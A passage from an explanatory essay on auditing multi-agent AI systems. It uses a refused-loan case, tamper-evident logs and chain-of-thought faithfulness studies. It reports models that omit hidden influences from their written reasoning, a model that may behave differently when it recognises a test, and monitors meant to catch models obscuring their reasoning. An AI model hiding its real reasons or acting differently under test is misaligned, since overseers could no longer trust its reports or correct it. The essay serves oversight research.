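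The order also came more than two years after the lawsuit began. Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs* reports that the company then had another 30 days to produce tens of thousands of documents.

The 1% target is the part of the case most relevant to multi-agent systems. For a 20-day stay, a 1% margin is less than five hours. If the margin applied to the average over many patients, staff could depart from individual predictions but could not give patients much more care overall. The lender could similarly require an employee's approval for each refusal but penalise employees who often overrule the decision agent. The trace would show a human approval every time, and only the personnel records would show that employees were under pressure to give it.

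The case differs from the loan applicant's in other ways. UnitedHealth owns the company that developed nH Predict, so one court order could cover both companies' records. The loan applicant would need records from a lender and three independent suppliers. It is also easier to check a predicted length of stay against the actual stay than to detect an omission in a written summary.

### Models that people can read

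A more ambitious claim is that developers could make the model itself understandable. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made this case in 2019 in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. Her argument was mainly about tabular data, in which each column has a clear meaning, such as age or number of previous offences. She argued that simple models often perform about as well as complicated ones on such data.

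One of Rudin's examples is a model that predicts rearrest with three short rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin also objected to adding a separate explanation to an opaque model, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the original model unnecessary. A readable model needs no separate explanation, because its own rules produce the decision.

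Cofone and Strandburg similarly hold that using a more explainable model often reduces performance only slightly. But this evidence does not establish whether the same is true of language models. Rudin's rules work only on columns that already contain the right facts, whereas the lender uses the document agent to extract those facts from untidy bank statements.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao and colleagues, November 2025), researchers at OpenAI tested a language model design intended to be easier to understand. In an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, each neuron connects to many others. Gao and colleagues trained small models with most parameters forced to zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For each of a set of simple tasks, they then removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its ability to do the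 task. The part that remained, called a circuit, was sometimes small enough to understand completely.

One task was to close a quoted piece of text in Python code with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit detects the opening mark, identifies its kind and copies that information to where the closing mark belongs. The researchers checked that the circuit could do the task on its own and that the model failed without it. Circuit tracing, by contrast, studies a stand-in that may work differently from the original.

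On these tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of comparable capability. Their models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and much of the computation in them remains unexplained.

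The running cost might be acceptable for important decisions. If an ordinary model used one cent of computing to read an applicant's statements, a sparse one would use €1 to €10 at the same ratio, which a lender could afford on a €12,000 loan. Training is a bigger obstacle, because a model that normally cost €50 million to train would cost €5 billion to €50 billion. Nobody has shown that the ratio, or the readability, would hold at that size. Opacity is therefore avoidable for many tabular decisions with modest sacrifice, but it remains unavoidable in the models that run agents if they are to perform as well as they do today.

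### Opacity that disclosure does not remove

The main objection to this view is that disclosure would end secrecy but leave the third of Burrell's forms, the opacity of machine learning itself, largely untouched. If the lender and its suppliers disclosed everything that Kroll, Cofone and Strandburg ask for, the applicant would learn about the 40% cap, the error rates and the missing €800. But nobody would know why the model misclassified client payments as transfers, or which other payments it might misclassify.

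*Stop comparing spells*, an article on quantitative medicine, distinguishes compositional methods, which people can break down into understandable steps, from holistic ones, whose outputs emerge from the system as a whole. It classes deep neural networks as holistic. Researchers have used circuit tracing to find some readable steps inside them, so the division is less sharp than it sounds, but it is useful for multi-agent systems. The lender's sequence of handoffs is compositional, but each agent's model is still mostly holistic, so disclosure explains the handoffs much better than it explains the models.

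Strandburg's *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019) examines decisions in which some parties set the goals, others turn the goals into criteria, and others apply the criteria to individual cases. All of them need explanations from one another. Strandburg argues that much of a system's design can be explained, but she accepts that an inscrutable model makes it harder to judge whether the criteria will work in unusual cases, and harder for data scientists and subject experts to work together.

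The self-employed applicant is one of those unusual cases. Suppose 5% of applicants have irregular incomes, and the document agent misreads 40% of their statements but only 1% of everyone else's. Its overall error rate would be just under 3%, which might look acceptable. A loan officer who knew how freelancers are paid might have spotted the problem in a written rule, but the model has no written rule for her to read. Separate error rates for each type of income would also reveal the problem, but only if someone thought to request them.

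Kroll replies to Burrell that complexity is also a choice. Aircraft systems are complex, yet their makers give robust guarantees of safety. Engineers in such fields specify invariants, which are properties that must always hold, and design the system around them. The lender could require every summary to account for all deposits, either as income or as a listed exclusion, and use ordinary software to compare the total with the statements. This check would have exposed the €800 at the first handoff, without anyone having to interpret a model.

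The same approach cannot guarantee that the agent classifies each deposit correctly. Nobody has written a rule that separates client payments from transfers in every case, which is why the lender uses a language model. For this part of the task, Kroll's method depends on testing, which gives only an error rate.

Tests are informative only if a system behaves the same way in use. Anthropic's blackmail experiment suggests that a language model may behave differently if it recognises a test. This is a serious problem for someone testing for hidden objectives. It matters less for the lender, which can check the document agent's work on real applications.

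The lender also decides which applications the model handles. If the lender cannot find a readable model for irregular incomes, it can send those applicants' statements to a clerk.

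## The view that records of conduct are enough

The first two views disagree about how much of an agent system people could understand. On a third view, a regulator can do most of its work without settling that question. It needs to know what the system did, which rule it acted under, and who was responsible, and ordinary software can record this without anyone examining the model's parameters. Financial auditors similarly compare payments with contracts and approvals, without studying the thought processes of the people who made the payments.

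Pinacho-Davidson (2026), in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, argues for this approach on practical grounds. Many companies rent their models as a service and cannot inspect them, but they can examine the prompts, retrieved documents, business rules and tools in the software they run around the model. Pinacho-Davidson would therefore treat the model as a black box and audit the application. Every relevant interaction would produce a digitally signed report on the context, the sources, the components involved and the decisions taken.

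In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) define accountability as the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and who was responsible if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces, keeps and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. The evidence they want concerns tool calls, file operations, approvals, delegation and other actions that a policy might cover, but not the model's internal states.

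Their main claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This makes records necessary, but whether they are enough depends on what a regulator is trying to find out.

### The five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues begin with the answer that an auditor should be able to give and work back to the evidence it requires. They write the answer as a list of five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

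- s is the action under audit, such as the refusal of the loan.
- c is the context in which it happened, including earlier attempts, approvals and handoffs.
- ν is the verdict, "comply" or "violate", under a stated policy.
- r is the component or chain of components responsible.
- σ is whatever protects the record against later changes.

Each part depends on a different property of the system, which Nian and colleagues call action recoverability, lifecycle coverage, policy checkability, responsibility attribution and evidence integrity. Any one can fail while the others hold. In one of their examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the email, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or found a way around a block.

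### The refused loan in numbers

Nian and colleagues define two measures for each property. The refused loan shows how they work, with some invented details.

Suppose the three agents took 20 relevant actions. The document agent made 12 calls to extract text from a year of bank statements and repeated two that had failed. The agents handed work to one another twice. The policy agent looked up the lending policy and queried the credit register. The decision agent refused the loan and sent the letter. The log omits the two repeated calls and the policy lookup.

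An auditor needs an action's type, time, input and output to reconstruct it. The 12 entries for text extraction lack the output, while the other five entries have all four fields. A full chain of responsibility includes both the agent that acted and the department that started the run, but the entries for the refusal and the letter name only the agent.

| Property | Measure | Calculation | Result |
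|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the record | 17 / 20 | 85% |
| | Average share of needed fields, among recorded actions | (12 × 0.75 + 5 × 1) / 17 | 82% |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of phases that the record shows | 6 / 7 | 86% |
| | Total length of the missing phases | The repeated calls | 2 steps |
| Policy checkability | Share of rules that the record can decide | 6 / 10 | 60% |
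| | Time from a violation until the record reveals it | No violation found | Undefined |
| Responsibility attribution | Share of relevant actions with a full chain | 15 / 20 | 75% |
| | Average number of links recovered | (15 × 2 + 2 × 1) / 20 | 1.6 of 2 |
| Evidence integrity | Level of protection, from 0 to 3 | Ordinary database | 0 |
| | Time needed to verify the record | Nothing to verify | None |

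The log scores 82% for the completeness of its fields, but the extracted text is missing from every entry where an auditor would want to compare it with the summary. The average can hide this gap because it gives the extracted text the same weight as the time of the call.

The calculation also requires the number 20, which cannot be found in the log. An auditor who sees 17 entries has no reason to suspect that three are missing without another source, such as the text-extraction tool's own count of calls.

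Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if it reaches a chosen threshold on seven of the ten measures. The other three (the time to detect a violation, the average number of links and the time to verify the record) only describe the quality of an audit. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the thresholds. A lender that chose its own thresholds could set the one for decidable rules at 60% and pass.

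### One missing field

The 60% figure is based on ten rules. One requires the policy agent to use the current version of the lending policy, which is undecidable from the log because the lookup is missing. Three more require a member of staff to approve every refusal, to do so before the letter goes out, and to have authority over loans of that size. These are also undecidable because the lender's log format has no field for approvals.

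Nian and colleagues state this as a general result. An auditor can decide whether a rule was followed only if every field the rule requires survives somewhere in the log entries that could help to decide it, however many other events the system logs.

The proof takes a few lines because the result follows almost directly from the definition, and Nian and colleagues say that it is not deep. The result matters to anyone who designs a log. In the refused loan, the lender broke its own rules because nobody approved the refusal, but an approved refusal would have left exactly the same record. One extra field for approval would distinguish the two cases, which even ten million more entries in the current format could not do.

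The extra field is useful only if someone trustworthy fills it in. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, works through a constructed case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the agent's own chat interface. The firm's policy requires a person to approve a permission on a separate authorization server, and the permission must name the recipient and the attachment. The server has no such permission for this email, but the mail gateway delivered it.

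If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the firm's claim, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, an auditor would need evidence that the records cover every relevant email and that each one complied. If the evidence neither contradicts nor supports the claim, it is undecidable. Zhao and colleagues would therefore have the firm state in advance which policy and period its claim covers, which records are needed to test it, who writes those records, and how the auditor will judge the claim.

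A lender could apply the same method to its refusals, but the record would still not show what the approver understood, which Zhao and colleagues list as inaccessible. It also would not show the kind of pressure on staff that the plaintiffs in the nH Predict case are looking for in personnel files.

### Records that resist alteration

All of these measures assume that nobody has changed the record. *Auditable Agents* distinguishes four levels of protection:

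- At level 0, anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- At level 1, the log is append-only. Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds each entry to the others.
- At level 2, a chain of hashes links the entries.
- At level 3, digital signatures let an outsider verify the entries without relying on the system that produced them.

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from data and that changes if the data changes. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the previous one:

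hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If an employee changed the income in the stored summary from €2,100 to €2,900, the hash of that entry would no longer match the link in the next entry. The log is therefore tamper-evident, meaning an auditor can detect the change, although nothing prevents it.

The lender itself is harder to guard against. If it controls the whole log, it can change an entry and recalculate every later hash. Signatures do not help if the lender also holds the signing key. Someone outside the lender has to keep a checkpoint, a copy of a recent hash that the lender cannot alter.

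*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a public blockchain for this. The software groups events into batches and publishes only one hash per batch, so no content leaves the company. On artificial workloads, the full system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and it detected every edit, deletion and reordering without false alarms. Publishing the hashes cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. For the 20 actions in the refused loan, the totals would be about a millisecond, 10 kilobytes and less than a tenth of a cent. Keeping the full contents of the messages and statements would take more storage.

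But an unaltered log may still be incomplete. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because their recorder protects only the events that reach it. The lender could leave the policy lookup out of the log every time and still present a valid hash chain. The recorder also cannot guarantee that new entries are true after an attacker takes over the computer that runs the agent.

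Zhao and colleagues propose comparing the log with a record that the agent does not write and cannot bypass when it takes any relevant action. The credit register could keep such a record of the queries it receives. At a handoff, the sending and receiving suppliers can each keep a copy of the message. Having separate companies involved makes a complete trace harder to assemble, but also harder for any one company to falsify. No such second record exists for the document agent's classification of the deposits, which happens inside one model.

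### Evidence that the approach works

Nian and colleagues offer as evidence a survey of existing software, a test of recording while agents act, and a test of what investigators can recover without logs. All three rely on tools that members of their group built.

For the survey, a program called Agent Audit scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects without running it. It reported 617 security findings and classed 269 of them as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept a model's output without checking it. Nian and colleagues infer that projects with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to meet the stricter requirements of auditing.

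The inference is plausible but weak, because a project could have an insecure tool and keep excellent logs, or have secure tools and keep none. The count may also include many false positives, since only 134 findings were in the highest confidence tier. When a later version of the program scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it classified 615 of its 680 raw findings as likely false positives. This suggests that many of the 617 could be harmless too, although that scan used a different version of the program on different software. The scan is therefore poor evidence of how many agent systems keep adequate records.

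The test of recording is more convincing. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the operator's rules, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. It writes a signed, hash-chained record of each decision. Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. By comparison, a model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis is slower than the flight recorder because it also checks each call and sends it over a network connection.

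Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a selected test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, if each application involved 20 checked calls and the errors were independent, about one in five applications would have at least one false alarm. The lender would have to pay people to handle the false alarms or loosen the checks.

Aegis records which agent made a call but only part of the chain of delegation behind it, a gap that matters more for multi-agent systems. In the case of the refused loan, it would show that the decision agent sent the letter but might not connect the letter to the document agent's summary.

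The third test covers cases where the logs are missing. Each agent's software slightly biases its choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor with the keys can look for these statistical patterns in the finished text and infer which agent wrote each passage. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, its agent-level accuracy was 22% to 24%, while the comparison methods reached at most about 4%.

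This works only if the supplier prepared for it before the text was written, and Nian and colleagues have not tested it against someone who tries to remove the patterns. It also identifies the agent that chose the words, which may not be the agent that supplied the information. The decision agent wrote every word of the refusal letter, so the method would point to that agent and miss the document agent's mistake.

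Nobody has yet combined these parts in an audit of one working system. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this and say that all their evidence comes from open-source projects. They have shown that checked, tamper-evident records require little computing time, but they have not shown that an auditor using those records would reach the right verdict.

### Audit trails and explanation packets

Other researchers would record different things. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) follows a model from its training data to its use, with particular attention to the people who make decisions about it. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Minimal Explanation Packet, a compact record that an agent system would produce for each decision.

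| | Audit trail | Minimal Explanation Packet |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | The life of a model, including its deployment and later incidents | One decision by an agent |
| Technical contents | Versions of models, datasets, prompts and settings; training and test results; deployments and rollbacks; data about requests and responses | A plan summary with rejected alternatives; references to sources, with their hashes; the inputs, outputs and errors of tools |
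| Rules and approvals | Approvals, waivers of normal controls, and formal statements about matters such as licensing | Safeguards that the decision triggered; disparities between groups |
| Protection | Hash chain, with optional signatures | Signatures and timestamps |
| Other contents | Incidents and the response to them | Estimates of energy, carbon emissions and computing steps |
| Stage | Open-source prototype | Proposal without a trial |

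Each entry in an audit trail has an identifier, a time, the system and person or program involved, the type of event, the model, dataset and deployment concerned, further details, and two hashes. An entry for an approval also records the person who decided, the reason, the scope and any conditions.

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the trail with an imaginary bank whose mortgage assistant recommends an unsuitable product to a customer. Investigators could use the trail to find out which version of the model was running, with which prompts, and who approved its release. They would still have to study other logs and interview staff to learn why the customer received bad advice.

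For the refused loan, an audit trail could show who decided to give the policy agent a summary instead of the bank statements, and why. Kroll wants operators to record this sort of decision. The trail would probably not contain the missing €800. Nian and colleagues point out that the trail follows the stages of a model's life and does not record an agent's tool calls, retries and delegation in the same detail.

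The explanation packet comes closer to the individual case because it would contain the document agent's tool calls and the hashes of the statements that agent read. Raza and colleagues suggest linking the packets of several agents so that an auditor could trace a result back through the handoffs.

They also propose a gate that holds a decision back until its packet passes four checks. The packet must have a valid signature, its hashes must match the trace, the agent's actions must match its plan closely enough, and any disparity between groups must stay below a set limit. If a check fails, the system alerts a person and reverses the decision. The last check is hard to apply to a single loan because a disparity only appears across many decisions, so the packet would have to carry a running figure.

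The document agent's packet would probably pass, because the agent planned to add up the deposits and did so, and its record of this would be authentic. The packet would preserve the evidence of the error, but the gate would not stop the letter.

### What happened and why

Critics object that a log records what a system did but not why. Ojewale and colleagues concede this about their own design, which verifies the order of events but not that one caused another.

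Defenders can reply that the record is enough to answer many questions about why a system acted as it did. The policy agent reported a fail because the summary gave an income of €2,100. Anyone with the summary and the statements can see that the summary is wrong. A regulator can then require the lender to reconsider the application, even if the regulator doesn't know why the model labelled the payments as transfers. The case can also be rerun from the stored inputs.

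Like disclosure, records of conduct work better for the handoffs than for the models. Someone would still have to test the document agent on many statements to prevent the next mistake or count the applicants it affects.

A harder problem is that an agent system can follow every recorded rule and still be wrong. Suppose the lender adds its approval field, and an employee reads the summary and approves the refusal on time. The check might now return "comply" for all ten rules, even though the applicant should have got her loan. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to structural rules, which a program can check from the fields of a record. This excludes a rule such as "The summary must describe the applicant's income correctly", because someone has to judge what each payment was.

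A well-chosen structural rule can catch some of these errors. If every summary had to account for all deposits, either as income or as a listed exclusion, a program could have found the €800 in the record. But the lender would have had to think of the rule beforehand. Records are therefore enough to judge conduct against rules written in a form a program can check, although they are weaker evidence that the rules were adequate.

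The designs also differ on whether to record an agent's written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the chain of thought and store only the action that the model proposed. They argue that written reasoning varies between models and versions and raises questions of privacy and intellectual property, and that the supplier's contract may forbid customers to log it. The explanation packet includes a summary of the plan. Its gate can show that the agent followed the plan, but the plan can omit why the agent acted, so the value of recording such text depends on how faithfully it reflects the agent's actual reasons.

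### Privacy and confidentiality

The tests show that recording adds little delay, so the main drawback is what the records contain. A full record of the refused loan would include a year of the applicant's bank statements. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may hold the whole task, intermediate reasoning and retrieved personal data, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. It also reports that a cybersecurity centre at the US standards institute NIST lists the integrity of audit trails as a current gap. By keeping fuller records, a lender could therefore create a new risk for its customers.

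Nian and colleagues answer that cost and privacy are reasons to design the evidence better, through selective recording, redaction and encryption. They do not show which of these methods would preserve enough detail for an audit. This is difficult because their own result on missing fields implies that a rule becomes undecidable if the lender redacts a field it requires.

Storing only a hash of each statement in the log would partly solve this problem. The applicant could later supply her own copy, and if its hash matched the one in the log, the auditor would know that the agent had received that document. The lender would not need to keep it. The copy must be the same digital file, since even a new scan of the same page would have a different hash.

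Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of every event with a separate key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand would receive the keys to those three and could not read the rest. The arrangement depends on the company's cooperation. A court or regulator that obtained the key for a whole batch could read every event in it.

Companies may also want to keep the contents of their logs confidential from one another. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a supplier could publish a signed reference to a log entry with a few harmless details, such as the model version. The lender could then verify that the entry exists and has not changed, while the document agent's supplier keeps the contents private. The lender could ask to see the entry, but it would learn nothing about the €800 until the supplier agreed to open it.

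### What builders want from records

A busy system can generate millions of records, as Ojewale and colleagues note, so auditors need software to search them. The structure of the records makes a large difference to how many of the results are relevant. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared searches of their structured log with ordinary text searches. When they looked for events in which a safeguard had acted, every result from the structured log was relevant, compared with 1.3% of the results from the text search. For delegation between agents, 7.7% of the text search results were relevant. The logs were artificial, and the questions suited the fields that the researchers had chosen.

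In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people who build multi-agent systems about what they want to see. All worked at one large technology company, eight in technical roles and five in others such as design and product management. All had built at least a working prototype.

Several described needs that a record of conduct would meet. One wanted an audit log of the interactions between agents, including what information they fetched and how they chose their tools, to work out why something had happened. Another wanted to know what information an agent had each time it made a decision, because errors could enter there. In the case of the refused loan, such a record would show that the policy agent had only the summary.

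The builders thought that different people should see different records. One said developers need detail to isolate a bug, while users are better served by a clear account of how the system works and its pros and cons. Naik and colleagues warn that details meant for developers may overwhelm users, and that simplified accounts may leave out what a compliance audit requires. The loan applicant would need an extract showing the summary beside her deposits, and an auditor would need the complete record from which the lender made the extract.

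The "catch-22" in the title comes from a builder who thought transparency was essential for long-term trust. It was rarely a priority at the start, in this builder's view, because prospective customers first want proof that the system works. Another builder said that developers usually think about transparency when something goes wrong, and that "usually people don't care until it is relevant for them".

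The study is small, covers builders at a single company, and includes no auditors, regulators or people affected by an agent's decisions. Its account of builders' priorities still points to a practical weakness of the third view. Investigators cannot recover a field that the system never recorded and left no other trace of. Signing a log after an incident does not establish that the log was accurate before it was signed. The lender would have to add its approval field and arrange for an outside party to hold the checkpoints before the first applicant disputes a refusal.

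## Whether written reasoning matches the computation

A regulator who reads an agent's chain of thought needs to know whether it gives the real reasons for what the agent did.

Suppose the document agent in the refused loan wrote that the €800 must have come from transfers between the applicant's own accounts, because it arrived at irregular intervals and in uneven amounts. An engineer who believed this explanation would change how the agent handles irregular payments. But if the agent had actually classified the money as transfers because a payer's surname matched the applicant's, it would keep making the same mistake.

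Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set three conditions for calling a chain of thought faithful: its steps must be sound, the answer must depend on them, and they must disclose all the relevant causes. They count a statement as irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the model's answer unchanged. They do not require the text to match the computation step for step.

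Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning matches its computation by changing the prompt or the reasoning and seeing how this affects the answer. They do this because nobody can compare the reasoning with the whole computation directly.

### Planting a hint

Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 multiple-choice questions and notes the answers. She then adds a sentence to each question saying that a professor favours a particular option, always one the model did not choose. The model now picks the suggested option 300 times. Because answers vary from run to run, she also repeats the questions without the hint, and the model picks the same options 40 times. Of the 300 chains of thought that end in the suggested answer, 75 mention the professor.

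Chance can account for about 40 of the 300 answers, so the hint must have influenced at least 260, or 87%. Only 25% of the texts mention it. At least 185 of the other 225 therefore leave out something that helped produce the answer.

The researcher cannot tell which 185 they are. She also has not shown that the rest of the text is false, since the hint may have influenced the answer alongside considerations that the text describes accurately. A mention of the hint does not prove that the model used it to reach the answer, because a model can work out an answer and bring up the professor only as a final check. In most recent studies, another language model judges whether each text relies on the hint.

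*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) adapts the idea to decisions like the lender's. In one task, a model acts as a loan officer on 2,500 invented applications. The method searches for attributes that have a statistically significant effect on the model's decisions but rarely appear in its chain of thought.

### Cutting or altering the reasoning

Another kind of test changes the written reasoning rather than the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the chain of thought short and made the model answer immediately, inserted mistakes into the reasoning, or replaced it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model may have reached it before writing the reasoning.

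They found that the extent of such after-the-fact reasoning varied considerably between tasks and was not strongly related to how much the chain of thought improved accuracy. Answers to two sets of logical reasoning problems depended more on the written reasoning than answers to the other tasks did, possibly because the model could do little on those problems without it.

By this measure, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) points out that this result came from a single family of models. The measure also does not reliably distinguish dishonest text from unneeded text. A large model that can answer an easy question without written reasoning will keep its answer when someone deletes that reasoning, even if every deleted sentence was accurate.

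The opposite result is also ambiguous. If the document agent's label changes when an engineer deletes its reasoning, the label depended at least partly on that text, but the text could still have left out the surname.

### Results from 2023 to 2025

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged the example multiple-choice questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong. The models' explanations gave detailed justifications for the wrong answers and never mentioned the ordering. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

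Those models are now outdated. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length before answering. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and leaked grading code. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

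*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* describes a replication on thirty models. An automated research system at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the experiments, and people designed nearly all of them. Anthropic had written that its recent models no longer followed hints often enough for the test to work. In the replication, these models still followed them often enough, though less often when the hint was wrong.

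It could not reproduce the DeepSeek figures. R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and its chain of thought looked far more faithful. The choice of judge may explain part of the difference. Claude 3 Opus's judgments gave a result close to the published figure, but Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same texts significantly more faithful. Without an independent record of what influenced each answer, nobody can tell which judge was right.

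All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of the gap arose because models that first got a question wrong would have got it right on a second attempt even without the hint. When the replication excluded every question that a model had ever answered correctly without a hint, the gap fell to 19 points. A published percentage from a hint test therefore depends a good deal on who judged the text and how the researchers allowed for chance.

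Barez and colleagues also describe cases in which a model corrects an error without saying so. For example, it miscalculates a triangle's longest side as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13. Following the written steps would give the wrong answer, so the model did some of the computation without writing it down. They conclude that a chain of thought is not an explanation without further checks, although they would still use it for communication. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret a model, as did 16 of 42 medical papers.

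### Omission and falsehood

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test does not distinguish an incomplete account from an unfaithful one. A model's computation is spread over many parts of the network, so a short text has to leave most of it out.

They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, with at most 8 billion parameters. When an answer followed a hint, the chain of thought failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time. They then applied two tests to those chains of thought. One replaced the text with three dots. The other altered the model's parameters to make it unlearn individual reasoning steps, and checked whether its answer changed. For one model, at least half of the chains of thought that the unlearning test could assess contained a step that affected the answer. For another model, more chains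 of thought counted as faithful under the dots test than under the unlearning test.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question. If a model leaves out the hint only for brevity, some samples should mention it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 samples, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra samples hardly raised the chance of a mention.

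This is a reasonable objection to calling every omission a falsehood, but it does little to reassure a regulator. If attempts were independent, a model that mentioned the hint 13% of the time would have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. But the loan applicant's file contains only one chain of thought, and an omission made for brevity misleads its reader as much as any other.

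There is also no agreed standard for checking the tests. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tried several new measures on two models already ranked by how often they acknowledged hints. All the measures distinguished the models, but one reversed the ranking. Researchers have begun to build tasks in which the output reveals what the model must have computed along the way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that reviews this work, warns that the results are specific to those tasks.

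### What a monitor can predict

A regulator may only need to be able to tell from the chain of thought whether the agent broke a rule, rather than have a complete account of the computation. This property is called monitorability. It can be high even when the chain of thought is not perfectly faithful to the computation, and an accurate text can still have low monitorability if the reader misses the relevant line.

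Guan and colleagues set out to measure monitorability in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues adopt their definition in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026): "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". The property may concern an influence on the answer (whether a hint swayed it), the process (whether the model used a certain theorem) or the outcome (whether the agent cheated on a coding task).

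For influences, the score compares how often the text mentions the influence with how often the influence must have occurred:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

M = min(1, π / R)

Here p₁ is the rate of the suggested answer with the hint, p₀ is the rate without it, and π is the share of texts ending in the suggested answer that acknowledge the influence. In the professor example, R = (0.30 − 0.04) / 0.30 = 0.87, and M = 0.25 / 0.87 = 0.29. A score below 1 means that the texts mention the influence too rarely.

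A score of 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model could get this score by listing everything in the prompt as an influence. Guan and colleagues therefore also measure how often the monitor correctly reports no influence. Bürger and colleagues omit this measure, arguing that this kind of experiment rarely proves that an attribute had no effect.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be useful without being faithful. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but if it needs the scratchpad to carry out a complicated plan, traces of the plan should appear there.

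To test this, METR gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems that they had failed ten times out of ten, together with a clue to the answer. A correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles that the model had to work through. METR first applied a strict standard, which required the text to acknowledge the clue. The models did not reliably meet it, even on complex clues. METR also applied a relaxed standard, which a text could meet by showing every major step of the reasoning from clue to answer. Only three runs plausibly failed the relaxed standard, out of 21,272 with clues that the models could not use without a chain of thought.

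METR then had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the reasoning without seeing the prompt and decide whether there had been a clue. It recognised 99.3% of the runs that used one and correctly judged that there was no clue in 96.2% of the others. The results held up under modest attempts to make the models obscure their reasoning.

The experiment used mathematics problems and an admittedly unnatural prompt that made the models rely on the clues. False alarms would also be a problem wherever misconduct is rare. If 100 runs in 100,000 broke a rule, a monitor with these rates would catch 99 of them and wrongly flag about 3,800 others. Only about one alarm in 39 would be right, so the monitor would be useful for selecting cases for human review but not for deciding them.

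Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish two further questions: whether the monitor catches harmful behaviour, and whether it does better when it reads the chain of thought than when it sees only the agent's actions. If the actions alone reveal the misconduct, the chain of thought adds nothing, however faithful it is.

### Information that arrives through a tool

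Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message. But agents get much of their information from tools, and the lender's policy agent reads a summary that another agent wrote. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies ...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the hint's location makes a difference.

They tested 15 open-weight models, with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions that people disagree about, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt also contained evidence of the user's leanings. This evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and the same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Among the answers that followed the user's leanings, they counted how often the chain of thought included a stated decision to tailor the answer.

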